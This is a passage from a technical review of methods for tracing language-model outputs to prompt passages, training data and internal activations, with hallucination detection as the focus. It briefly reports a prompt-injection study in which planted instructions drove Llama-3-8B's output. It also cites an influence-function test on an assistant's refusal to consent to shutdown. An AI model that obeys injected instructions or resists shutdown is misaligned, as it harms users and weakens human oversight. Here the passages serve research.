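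This method scored between 82.7 and 86.4 on LongBench-Cite, depending on the model, compared with 79.1 for SelfCite. As with MIRAGE, these scores measure whether the cited sentences support the output. The researchers chose the head by matching meanings, without using deletions. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the citations are useful to a reader, but less direct evidence that the model relied on the cited sentences.

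### Influence through the model's own words

A statement may depend on a document only through something the model wrote earlier. *ContextCite* gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Tracing only the second sentence may reveal no source, because the first sentence stays in place when passages are deleted from the prompt, and it supplies the year. The problem is worse for models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, since the final answer may rely almost entirely on that reasoning.

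Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE that follows influence through these intermediate steps. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, including the model's own text. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the answer back to the prompt and adds up the paths. If A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influences are

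Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose a user asks how old the bridge was in 2000. The model first writes "It opened in 1932" and then "It was 68 years old". For the first sentence, 90 percent of the influence comes from the archive page and 10 percent from the question. For the second, 70 percent comes from the first sentence and 30 percent from the question. Tracing the age directly to the prompt assigns no influence to the archive page. CAGE includes the influence that passes through the first sentence, so it assigns the archive page 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, and the question the other 37 percent.

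Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested them on four small Llama and Qwen models. On math problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured how many of the necessary sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE increased this number in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average, but even the best combination gave such a share to only 64 percent of the necessary sentences. In deletion tests, CAGE's average gains were smaller, at 11 to 16 percent. The paper doesn't compare CAGE with ContextCite or AT2.

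CAGE's rescaling is also a problem for detecting hallucinations. The shares assigned to the prompt always sum to 1, so even if the model ignored every document and answered from parametric memory, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the documents and the question. Because CAGE drops negative scores, it would also not show that the guidebook made 1932 less likely.

### What an attribution has to specify

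These methods sometimes disagree because they answer different questions. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the proposed remedy is to state five things with every attribution:

- the quantity it explains, such as a probability or a log-probability,
- what stays fixed during the calculation,
- which output it explains, such as one token or the whole answer,
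- how the model generates text, for example one token at a time,
- which parts of the input can receive credit.

If an analyst investigating a hallucinated summary lets the model's own earlier words receive credit, those words may get most of it, and the source document may appear irrelevant. Nguyen calls the inference that the document is irrelevant the self-attribution fallacy. The earlier words help predict the next one, but this doesn't show which part of the document led to the false claim. To find out, the analyst has to keep the earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the parts of the document alone.

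In a test on 120 short questions with one model, the model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the credit and the user's question 25 percent. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words from receiving credit, almost half of the five most important prompt tokens changed on average. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its probability also reordered the results, although both describe the same prediction. The exact figures depend on the model and the gradient method, but a heat map is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens could receive credit and whether the method explained probability or log-probability.

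### Tracing failures on realistic tasks

Most of these tests use questions whose answers are in the prompt. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain 926 failures by small Qwen models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words in the prompt. They kept a case only if substituting the alternative corrected the model's response and the wrong token's logit had been clearly higher. Only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark met these conditions, so the method did not apply to most of them.

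In the usable cases, the researchers could use the scores for the input text to find a likely cause for most failures in following instructions, using tools and writing code. Many math failures remained unexplained, even after they traced influence through the model's layers. In one case, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The model had to calculate the correct digit, so there was no passage to trace it to.

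In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the request had little influence on that output, but it had a clear effect in a larger model. An analyst who looks only at the highest scores will miss this kind of failure, because recognizing it requires knowing which words *should* have mattered. The researchers judged that by hand. A model that gives too little weight to the archive page and writes the wrong year could show the same pattern, although the failures studied weren't chosen as hallucinations.

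### When a trace points to a passage, or to none

A high score shows that a passage influenced a statement, but the passage may be wrong, or the statement may misrepresent it. If the model gives the year work on the bridge began as the year it opened, a good trace will still lead to the sentence containing that year. A malicious instruction hidden in a document can also strongly influence the output. In 90 of 91 successful attacks of this kind on Llama-3-8B, *ContextCite* gave the planted text the highest score.

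A checker can still use the trace to decide where to look. In another ContextCite experiment, researchers gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two sets of questions, this method separated correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than giving the model the entire context.

Low scores for every passage suggest that the model answered from memory, but scores can also be low because passages duplicate each other or because the model relied on an earlier sentence in its answer. An answer from memory may well be right, so a detector that flags every answer not based on the documents would flag a date the model memorized correctly as well as one it confidently invented. Memory is less reliable for facts that appear in few texts, so it would help to know what the model saw in training.

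## How can an output be traced to the training data?

When a model answers without any documents in its prompt, the facts in its answer come from its weights, which were learned from the training text. In principle, researchers could apply the deletion test used for passages in a prompt by removing a document from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. But a single training run can cost millions of dollars, and there are billions of documents to test. Researchers therefore use cheaper methods, which don't all measure the same thing.

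### Matching, supporting and influencing

Suppose a model writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" without being given any documents to consult. A training document matches this output if it contains the same words. It supports the output if a reader could learn the fact from it. It influenced the output if training on it made the model more likely to write the sentence.

If a model generates the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", a quiz page with the question "True or false: the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932?" matches the output but doesn't support it. A newspaper report that begins "On 19 March 1932, crowds walked across Sydney's new bridge for the first time" supports the output but shares only short phrases with it. A history of Sydney in the 1930s that often mentions the bridge might have influenced the output even if it never gives the opening date.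 Only measuring influence requires access to the model, because influence depends on how the document changed the weights.

### Finding the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for matches in the full training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

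1. It finds every stretch of the model's response that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
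3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt plus the response.

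The tool can search trillions of tokens quickly because it sorts the corpus in advance. Its index lists every position in the training data, ordered by the text that follows, as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the tool looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that order. The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighboring entries, so one lookup is enough. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took 4.5 seconds per response on a machine without graphics processors.

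In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed training documents containing it, many with a link to the original web page, so a user could check the context. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as citations that support it. Thousands of documents may contain a common phrase, and the tool can't identify which of them influenced the output. It also retrieves matching text whether or not the text is true.

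OLMoTrace can also miss a real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. The new names broke up the matching text, and on snippets longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

Matches may also cover everything except the part a reader wants to check. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by an OLMo model and found that 86 percent of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent were in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap, but an invented date is also short. If the model wrote that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1935, the tool might highlight "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened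 in" and stop just before the error.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its output would change if a document were added to or removed from the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied this technique from classical statistics to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

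The derivation starts from what training does. It looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N training texts:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

The loss L of a text is its negative log-probability, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. At the best weights, θ*, no small change can reduce the average loss, so its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, is zero.

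Now give one document, z, a small extra share ε of the training. The best weights shift by some amount Δ, to a point where the total gradient is zero again. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. This gives

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

The last step is to go from the weights to the answer. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, its change is roughly its own gradient multiplied by Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the document on the answer:

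influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- −∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights.
- H⁻¹ corrects this push for the rest of the training data. If moving a weight would make many other texts less likely, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the correction shrinks the push. If other texts hardly depend on the weight, the push has a larger effect.
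- ∇f(θ*) gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has a single weight. The document pushes it upwards with a strength of 0.5, and the answer's log-probability rises by 2 for each unit the weight moves. If the curvature H is 4, the influence is 2 × 0.5 / 4, or 0.25. If H is 0.5, the same document has an influence of 2. Setting ε to 1/N estimates the effect of adding one copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N estimates the effect of removing one.

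### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is far too large to store, let alone invert.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent, so that each layer has its own smaller table. EK-FAC builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. A final correction adjusts the scale along each direction. In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the usual iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

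The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but developers stop training large models before that point, and many sets of weights may be equally good. Researchers can repair the formula by replacing the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix and adding a damping term. The repaired formula estimates something slightly different, namely how the document would change the model if the weights and the outputs on other texts had to stay close to what they are now. A high score is evidence of influence in this narrower sense, and may not match what retraining would show.

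### What influence looks like in large models

In the models that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence on an answer was spread over many training texts. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The top 1 percent of texts still accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

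The model generally did not copy its training data, but famous quotations were an exception. When it completed the opening of *Anna Karenina* or the Gettysburg Address, the most influential texts contained the passage almost word for word. This is a useful check on the method because it shows that influence functions can identify clear cases of memorization.

Larger models drew on training texts that were closer in meaning to the output. In one test, the output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked training texts, including an article about a coalition government, merely shared phrases with the output, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

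Influence also depended strongly on word order. Texts that mentioned "the first President of the United States" before "George Washington" influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the United States was". When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. Similarly, a sentence like "In 1932, Sydney opened its Harbour Bridge" might have little influence on a model's completion of "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", even though it supports the answer.

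### Comparing gradients

Even with a fast approximation of the Hessian, an influence function needs the gradient of every training text it considers. Searching a whole corpus this way costs about as much as training the model, and Grosse and colleagues could scan only a fraction of theirs. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made a full search possible by computing a compressed gradient for each text once and storing it. Their method, TrackStar, compares the stored gradients with the gradient of the answer. If training on a document and training on the answer would push the weights the same way, the document gets a high score:

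score = Ḡ(document) · Ḡ(answer), where G = R^(−½) P (∇Loss / √V)

V is the typical squared size of the gradient for each weight. Dividing by its square root prevents a few weights with very large gradients from dominating the score. P is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. R is a simplified approximation of the Hessian. It reduces the importance of directions that many texts share, including those that reflect the wording of the question rather than the fact. The bar over G means that the method scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long and irrelevant passages rank highest.

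Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. They used about 5,400 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For comparison, they searched the same passages with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that compares the meanings of texts. Neither uses information about the language model being traced.

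They measured support and influence separately. For support, an entailment model checked whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. Each fact scored 1 if the first passage stated it, 1/2 if the first supporting passage was in second place, 1/3 if it was in third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. For influence, they trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

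| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than plain text search at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce a fact, but much worse at finding passages that state it. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to contain the fact raised the answer's probability by less than the ones TrackStar chose (0.52 percent against 0.90 percent).

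A model can reach an answer through general patterns rather than by recalling a passage that states it. One model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top training passage for that answer was about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. In other cases the passage gave a useful hint, such as that a person whose native language was Dutch was born in Amsterdam. Some results were irrelevant, such as a passage about a gaming podcast for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

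The influence measure also has a bias. It shows how training on a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how the passage changed the model the first time. If the model has already learned a fact from a sentence, training on that sentence again may change little, so the measure could understate how much the sentence mattered.

### Should an influential passage serve as a citation?

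Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Under the Influence* by controlling the training data. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences about certain facts. For facts that only the first model learned, they tested whether attribution methods would identify the removed sentences.

For the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both of its parts, such as Paris and France. Another 66 percent mentioned just one. TrackStar did best on facts, closely followed by a method related to EK-FAC, and comparing raw gradients without correcting for curvature did worst. The models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to support the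 answer as models grew and trained for longer.

Removing the sentences also lowered accuracy less than one might expect, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts that Wikipedia covers well. The net drop understates the loss, because the test was multiple choice and deleting sentences about one fact sometimes helped the model with another by weakening a wrong option. The filter may also have missed some sentences. Still, the result suggests that a model can sometimes answer correctly without having trained on a text that states the fact.

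An influence score is therefore a poor basis for a citation. A reader who opened the passage about the Californian professor would learn nothing about where the runner died. A text search gives the reader something to check, but the result is a post-rationalization. A faithful citation would need to point to a passage that both supports the output and influenced it. A system could search for supporting passages first, then rank them by influence. But when thousands of texts each contributed a little, singling out one as "the source" would exaggerate its role.

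Influence is more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model behaves as it does or which data to change. Newer methods continue to improve on this measure. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards and away from a generated text, then check which training samples become easier or harder for it to predict.

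### Open data and the cost of a query

All these methods need the training data, which developers often keep secret. A company could run OLMoTrace on its own corpus, but outsiders can run it only for fully open models such as OLMo. Gradient methods also need the model's weights, so outsiders can use them only if the developer publishes both the weights and the data.

The methods differ widely in how much storage and computation they need. OLMoTrace stores its index on 40 terabytes of disks and answers in seconds. TrackStar's stored gradients take up 87 terabytes for a corpus of 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes, and TrackStar would first have to compute a gradient for every passage. With influence functions, Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by sharing one pass through the data among dozens of questions, or by using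 a text search to pick 10,000 candidates for each. The text search brings back the bias towards matching words, and could miss texts that influenced the model without resembling its answer.

### Where does a confabulation come from?

Tracing a false statement sometimes leads to a false document in the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) created such cases deliberately. It mixed 100 false examples, in which Canada was replaced with Korea, for instance, into 900 ordinary ones and fine-tuned models on the result. The models repeated the errors, and attribution methods had to find the examples responsible. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, includes a similar test. These experiments allow a fair comparison of methods because the right answer is known. But in the first experiment, a tenth of the data was false, and the researchers knew there was a source to find.

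Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search for training passages that had influenced 1,592 of their model's answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of them, it found a passage that supported the answer, and many of these answers were reasonable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed him as a comedian, and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the key said Australia. Both countries have a Victoria Park, so that error came from an ambiguous question rather than a false source. Most of the other influential passages were only partly related to the question, which suggests that the model was guessing.

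A model can also combine true texts into a false statement, even if no training document contains that statement. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, gave an OLMo model a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. The mention of the film made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for it but was not born in New York.

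To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues kept some words of a prompt, replaced the rest with other text, and counted how often the same hallucination recurred. For example, GPT-4o misidentified a paper from its web address as a famous paper on the Adam optimization method, and did so again when only fragments of the address remained among random words. The researchers then searched OLMo's training data for documents that contained each trigger, and calculated how many also contained the hallucinated words. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination. The correlation doesn't prove that these documents caused the errors, but it is consistent with the explanation that words that often occur together lead the model to a wrong answer.

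Tracing may reveal even less when a model invents a rare fact, such as a birthday it never saw. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors even with error-free training data. *PretrainRL* (2026) likewise attributes factual hallucinations mainly to the uneven distribution of facts in the training data rather than to false documents. Thousands of texts with other people's birthdays may have made the invented date seem plausible. A trace might list a few of them, but correcting or deleting those texts wouldn't fix the problem.

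Some false claims come from outside the training corpus. During reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions and learns from its own answers, which can contain invented facts. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes how the model can later recall these inventions as if they were knowledge. A search would miss them unless the developer had saved and indexed the practice answers.

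An empty search result is hard to interpret because the source may be missing from the index, may be worded differently, or may never have existed. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested whether short word sequences that are rare in the training data are a sign of hallucination. These sequences were a weak signal alone, but they added some information to the model's log-probabilities.

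### Finding a correction instead of a cause

Some systems use the word "tracing" for a different task. In *HART* (Liang, 2026), it means finding outside evidence about a hallucination. The system takes a false phrase that someone has already marked and searches 34,943 pieces of evidence from Wikipedia and official websites for text that contradicts it. If the phrase were "opened in 1935", a good result would be a page that gives the opening year as 1932.

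HART ranked suitable evidence first for 80 percent of the false phrases from a Qwen model and 75 percent of those from a Mistral model, compared with about 10 percent for BM25. However, Liang built the collection from evidence gathered for these same hallucinations, so it contained suitable evidence for nearly every phrase, and searching the open web would be harder.

The system also uses a text classifier to assign each error a "mechanism", such as overgeneralization or mixing up two entities. The classifier doesn't examine the model or its training data. It agreed with the annotations 83 percent of the time, but always choosing "fabrication heuristic" would do about as well, because about 84 percent of the errors in the dataset had that label.

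HART's evidence can still help a reader who wants to know the right date, and HART works for closed models because it doesn't need their training data. But someone has to notice the false statement first.

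## Can a detector read from internal states that a model is making something up?

A detector could flag invented statements as a model writes them if the model's activations differ between recalling a fact and guessing. Researchers have found such differences, most clearly in how models process familiar and unfamiliar names.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these differences with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

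x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a list of numbers the same length as the activation, b is a constant, and training keeps most of the strengths a at zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. Many features are active mainly on text with one recognizable property, which makes them easier to interpret than the raw activation.

The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature as the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature specific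 to basketball players would rank low.

The best features worked for all four types and were in the middle layers. One was active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature was also more active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect what the model writes by steering the chat version, which means strengthening a feature while the model processes a question. To do this, they added the feature's direction to the activations at the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the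 known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could produce hallucinations. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the steered model invented an answer, whereas the ordinary model declined to answer.

These interventions were strong, with the added direction about twice as large as the activation. But the team also added random features at the same strength as a control, and removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team had found the features in the base model, before any training to refuse, so fine-tuning seems to have used a distinction that already existed.

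The features also affect recall. Some attention heads move facts about an entity from its name to the point where the model writes the answer, and they attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention even to a known name.

Gemma 2 2B's answers don't reliably distinguish between entities it knows and those it doesn't. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favored "yes" even for unknown ones. Reading the model's activations could therefore reveal more than asking it.

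### How familiarity turns off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, and used it to map which features influenced each other on a given prompt. They then changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected from the map.

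Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to produce this kind of guess. When a user instead asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". So the model can refuse without detecting its own ignorance, because it refuses unless something in the question is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features.

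Steering mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The circuit can also fail without any steering. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model refused. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the known-answer features were inactive and the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

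Recognizing Karpathy's name was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. Similarly, a model might recognize the Sydney Harbour Bridge and then invent the name of the foreman who placed its last rivet. A detector that checks only whether the model recognizes a name would probably miss the invented answer.

This account of the circuit is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The Karpathy case shows that a hallucination can arise this way, but it does not show how often this happens.

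### From features to detectors

A detector needs only a number that tends to be higher when the answer is wrong, not a full account of the circuit. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that provides such a number in a smaller chat model, Gemma 2B. The feature is active on text like "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", and its strength just before the model answered separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73.

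A probe usually does better because it can combine information from the whole activation. An early example is *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* by Azaria and Mitchell (2023). According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that classifiers trained on activations predicted whether statements were true better than the probability of the text did. Probability alone is a poor guide because a true sentence with an unusual name or an awkward phrase can be less probable than a fluent false one.

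This evidence doesn't justify the word "lying" in the title. A successful probe shows that activations contain information related to truth, but not that the model uses this information, much less that it intends to deceive. Steering provides evidence of use, so the experiments on Gemma and Haiku matter even though neither produced a strong detector.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. If it recalls the answer, the responses should agree in meaning, while guesses should vary. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, which they described in *Nature* in 2024. Software groups the responses by meaning and computes how widely they spread over the groups:

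semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first meaning, p₂ is the probability of the second, and so on. A simple way to estimate each probability is to take the share of responses in that meaning's group, as *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) does in its comparison of detectors.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1923 and one means 1930. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. The answers must be grouped by meaning because, if the model phrased all ten differently, a measure based on wording would give 2.30 whether or not the years matched.

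The measure needs no training labels or access to activations, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. It detects inconsistency, so a model that repeats the same wrong year ten times scores 0.

To reduce computation, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer. Developers can create the training data automatically by sampling answers and computing their entropy, so nobody has to check which ones are true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe these probes as competitive with repeated sampling but somewhat less accurate.

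The name "semantic entropy probe" can be misleading in later comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, trains its "semantic entropy probe" on labels for correct and hallucinated answers. It is therefore an ordinary hallucination probe, and its results are little evidence of how well predicting entropy detects errors.

### Labelling invented names and dates

Semantic entropy suits short questions with one answer. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, most of them right, and the user needs to know which ones to doubt. Obeso and colleagues therefore built a detector that scores every token as the model writes it.

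The detector was trained to find invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies specific tokens, so software can flag it as soon as it appears. Checking a claim is slower because the claim may be spread over a sentence, and software usually has to wait for the sentence to end and then restate the claim. However, many errors connect real entities in a false way, which leaves no invented entity to flag.

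The training data came from questions that call for long, detailed answers on general topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the entities in a model's answers, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

### How the probe works

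The probe reads the activation h of each token at a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model, and computes the probability p that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives 88 percent, and a total of −2 gives 12 percent. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activation.

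Training is harder, because a label covers a whole entity while the error may be in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of span penalties)

The token penalty compares every token's score with the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity count as supported. Tokens inside an entity get ten times as much weight in this penalty because there are far fewer of them. The span penalty uses only the highest score, p, within each entity. It is −ln p for a hallucinated entity and −ln(1 − p) for a supported one.

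Suppose a model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge "opened in 1935", and the whole phrase is labelled "hallucinated". The probe gives the three words scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token penalties are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, so training would push up the scores of "opened" and "in", even though only the year is wrong. The span penalty is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the phrase. If the phrase were correct and had the same scores, the span penalty would be 2.30, because a single high score would be a false alarm.

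During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and can later focus on the tokens that reveal the error.

The team also trained a version with adapters, small sets of additional weights in the earlier layers. Adapters improve detection but, unlike a linear probe, also change the model's output. Adding a penalty for such changes can limit them. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUC of 0.89, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 53 percent of the time.

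### How well it works

The table gives the AUC of four detectors on text from Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities spread over the possible next tokens.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
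| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Part of the probes' large lead on long answers may reflect the task, since Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy to text it was not designed for. Simple measures were also more competitive on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy reached 0.94 on short answers and the linear probe reached 0.92.

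An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With its threshold set to flag 10 percent of the supported entities in LongFact, the adapter version found 72 percent of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 50 supported entities and 10 hallucinated ones, it would flag about 7 of the hallucinated ones and 5 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

The training data did not include the medical or mathematical questions. The result on mathematics is surprising, because a wrong solution may contain no invented entity. The probes may have learned a more general sign of error. However, the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length could explain part of the result.

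Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10, and more training data did not close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

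### How good are the labels?

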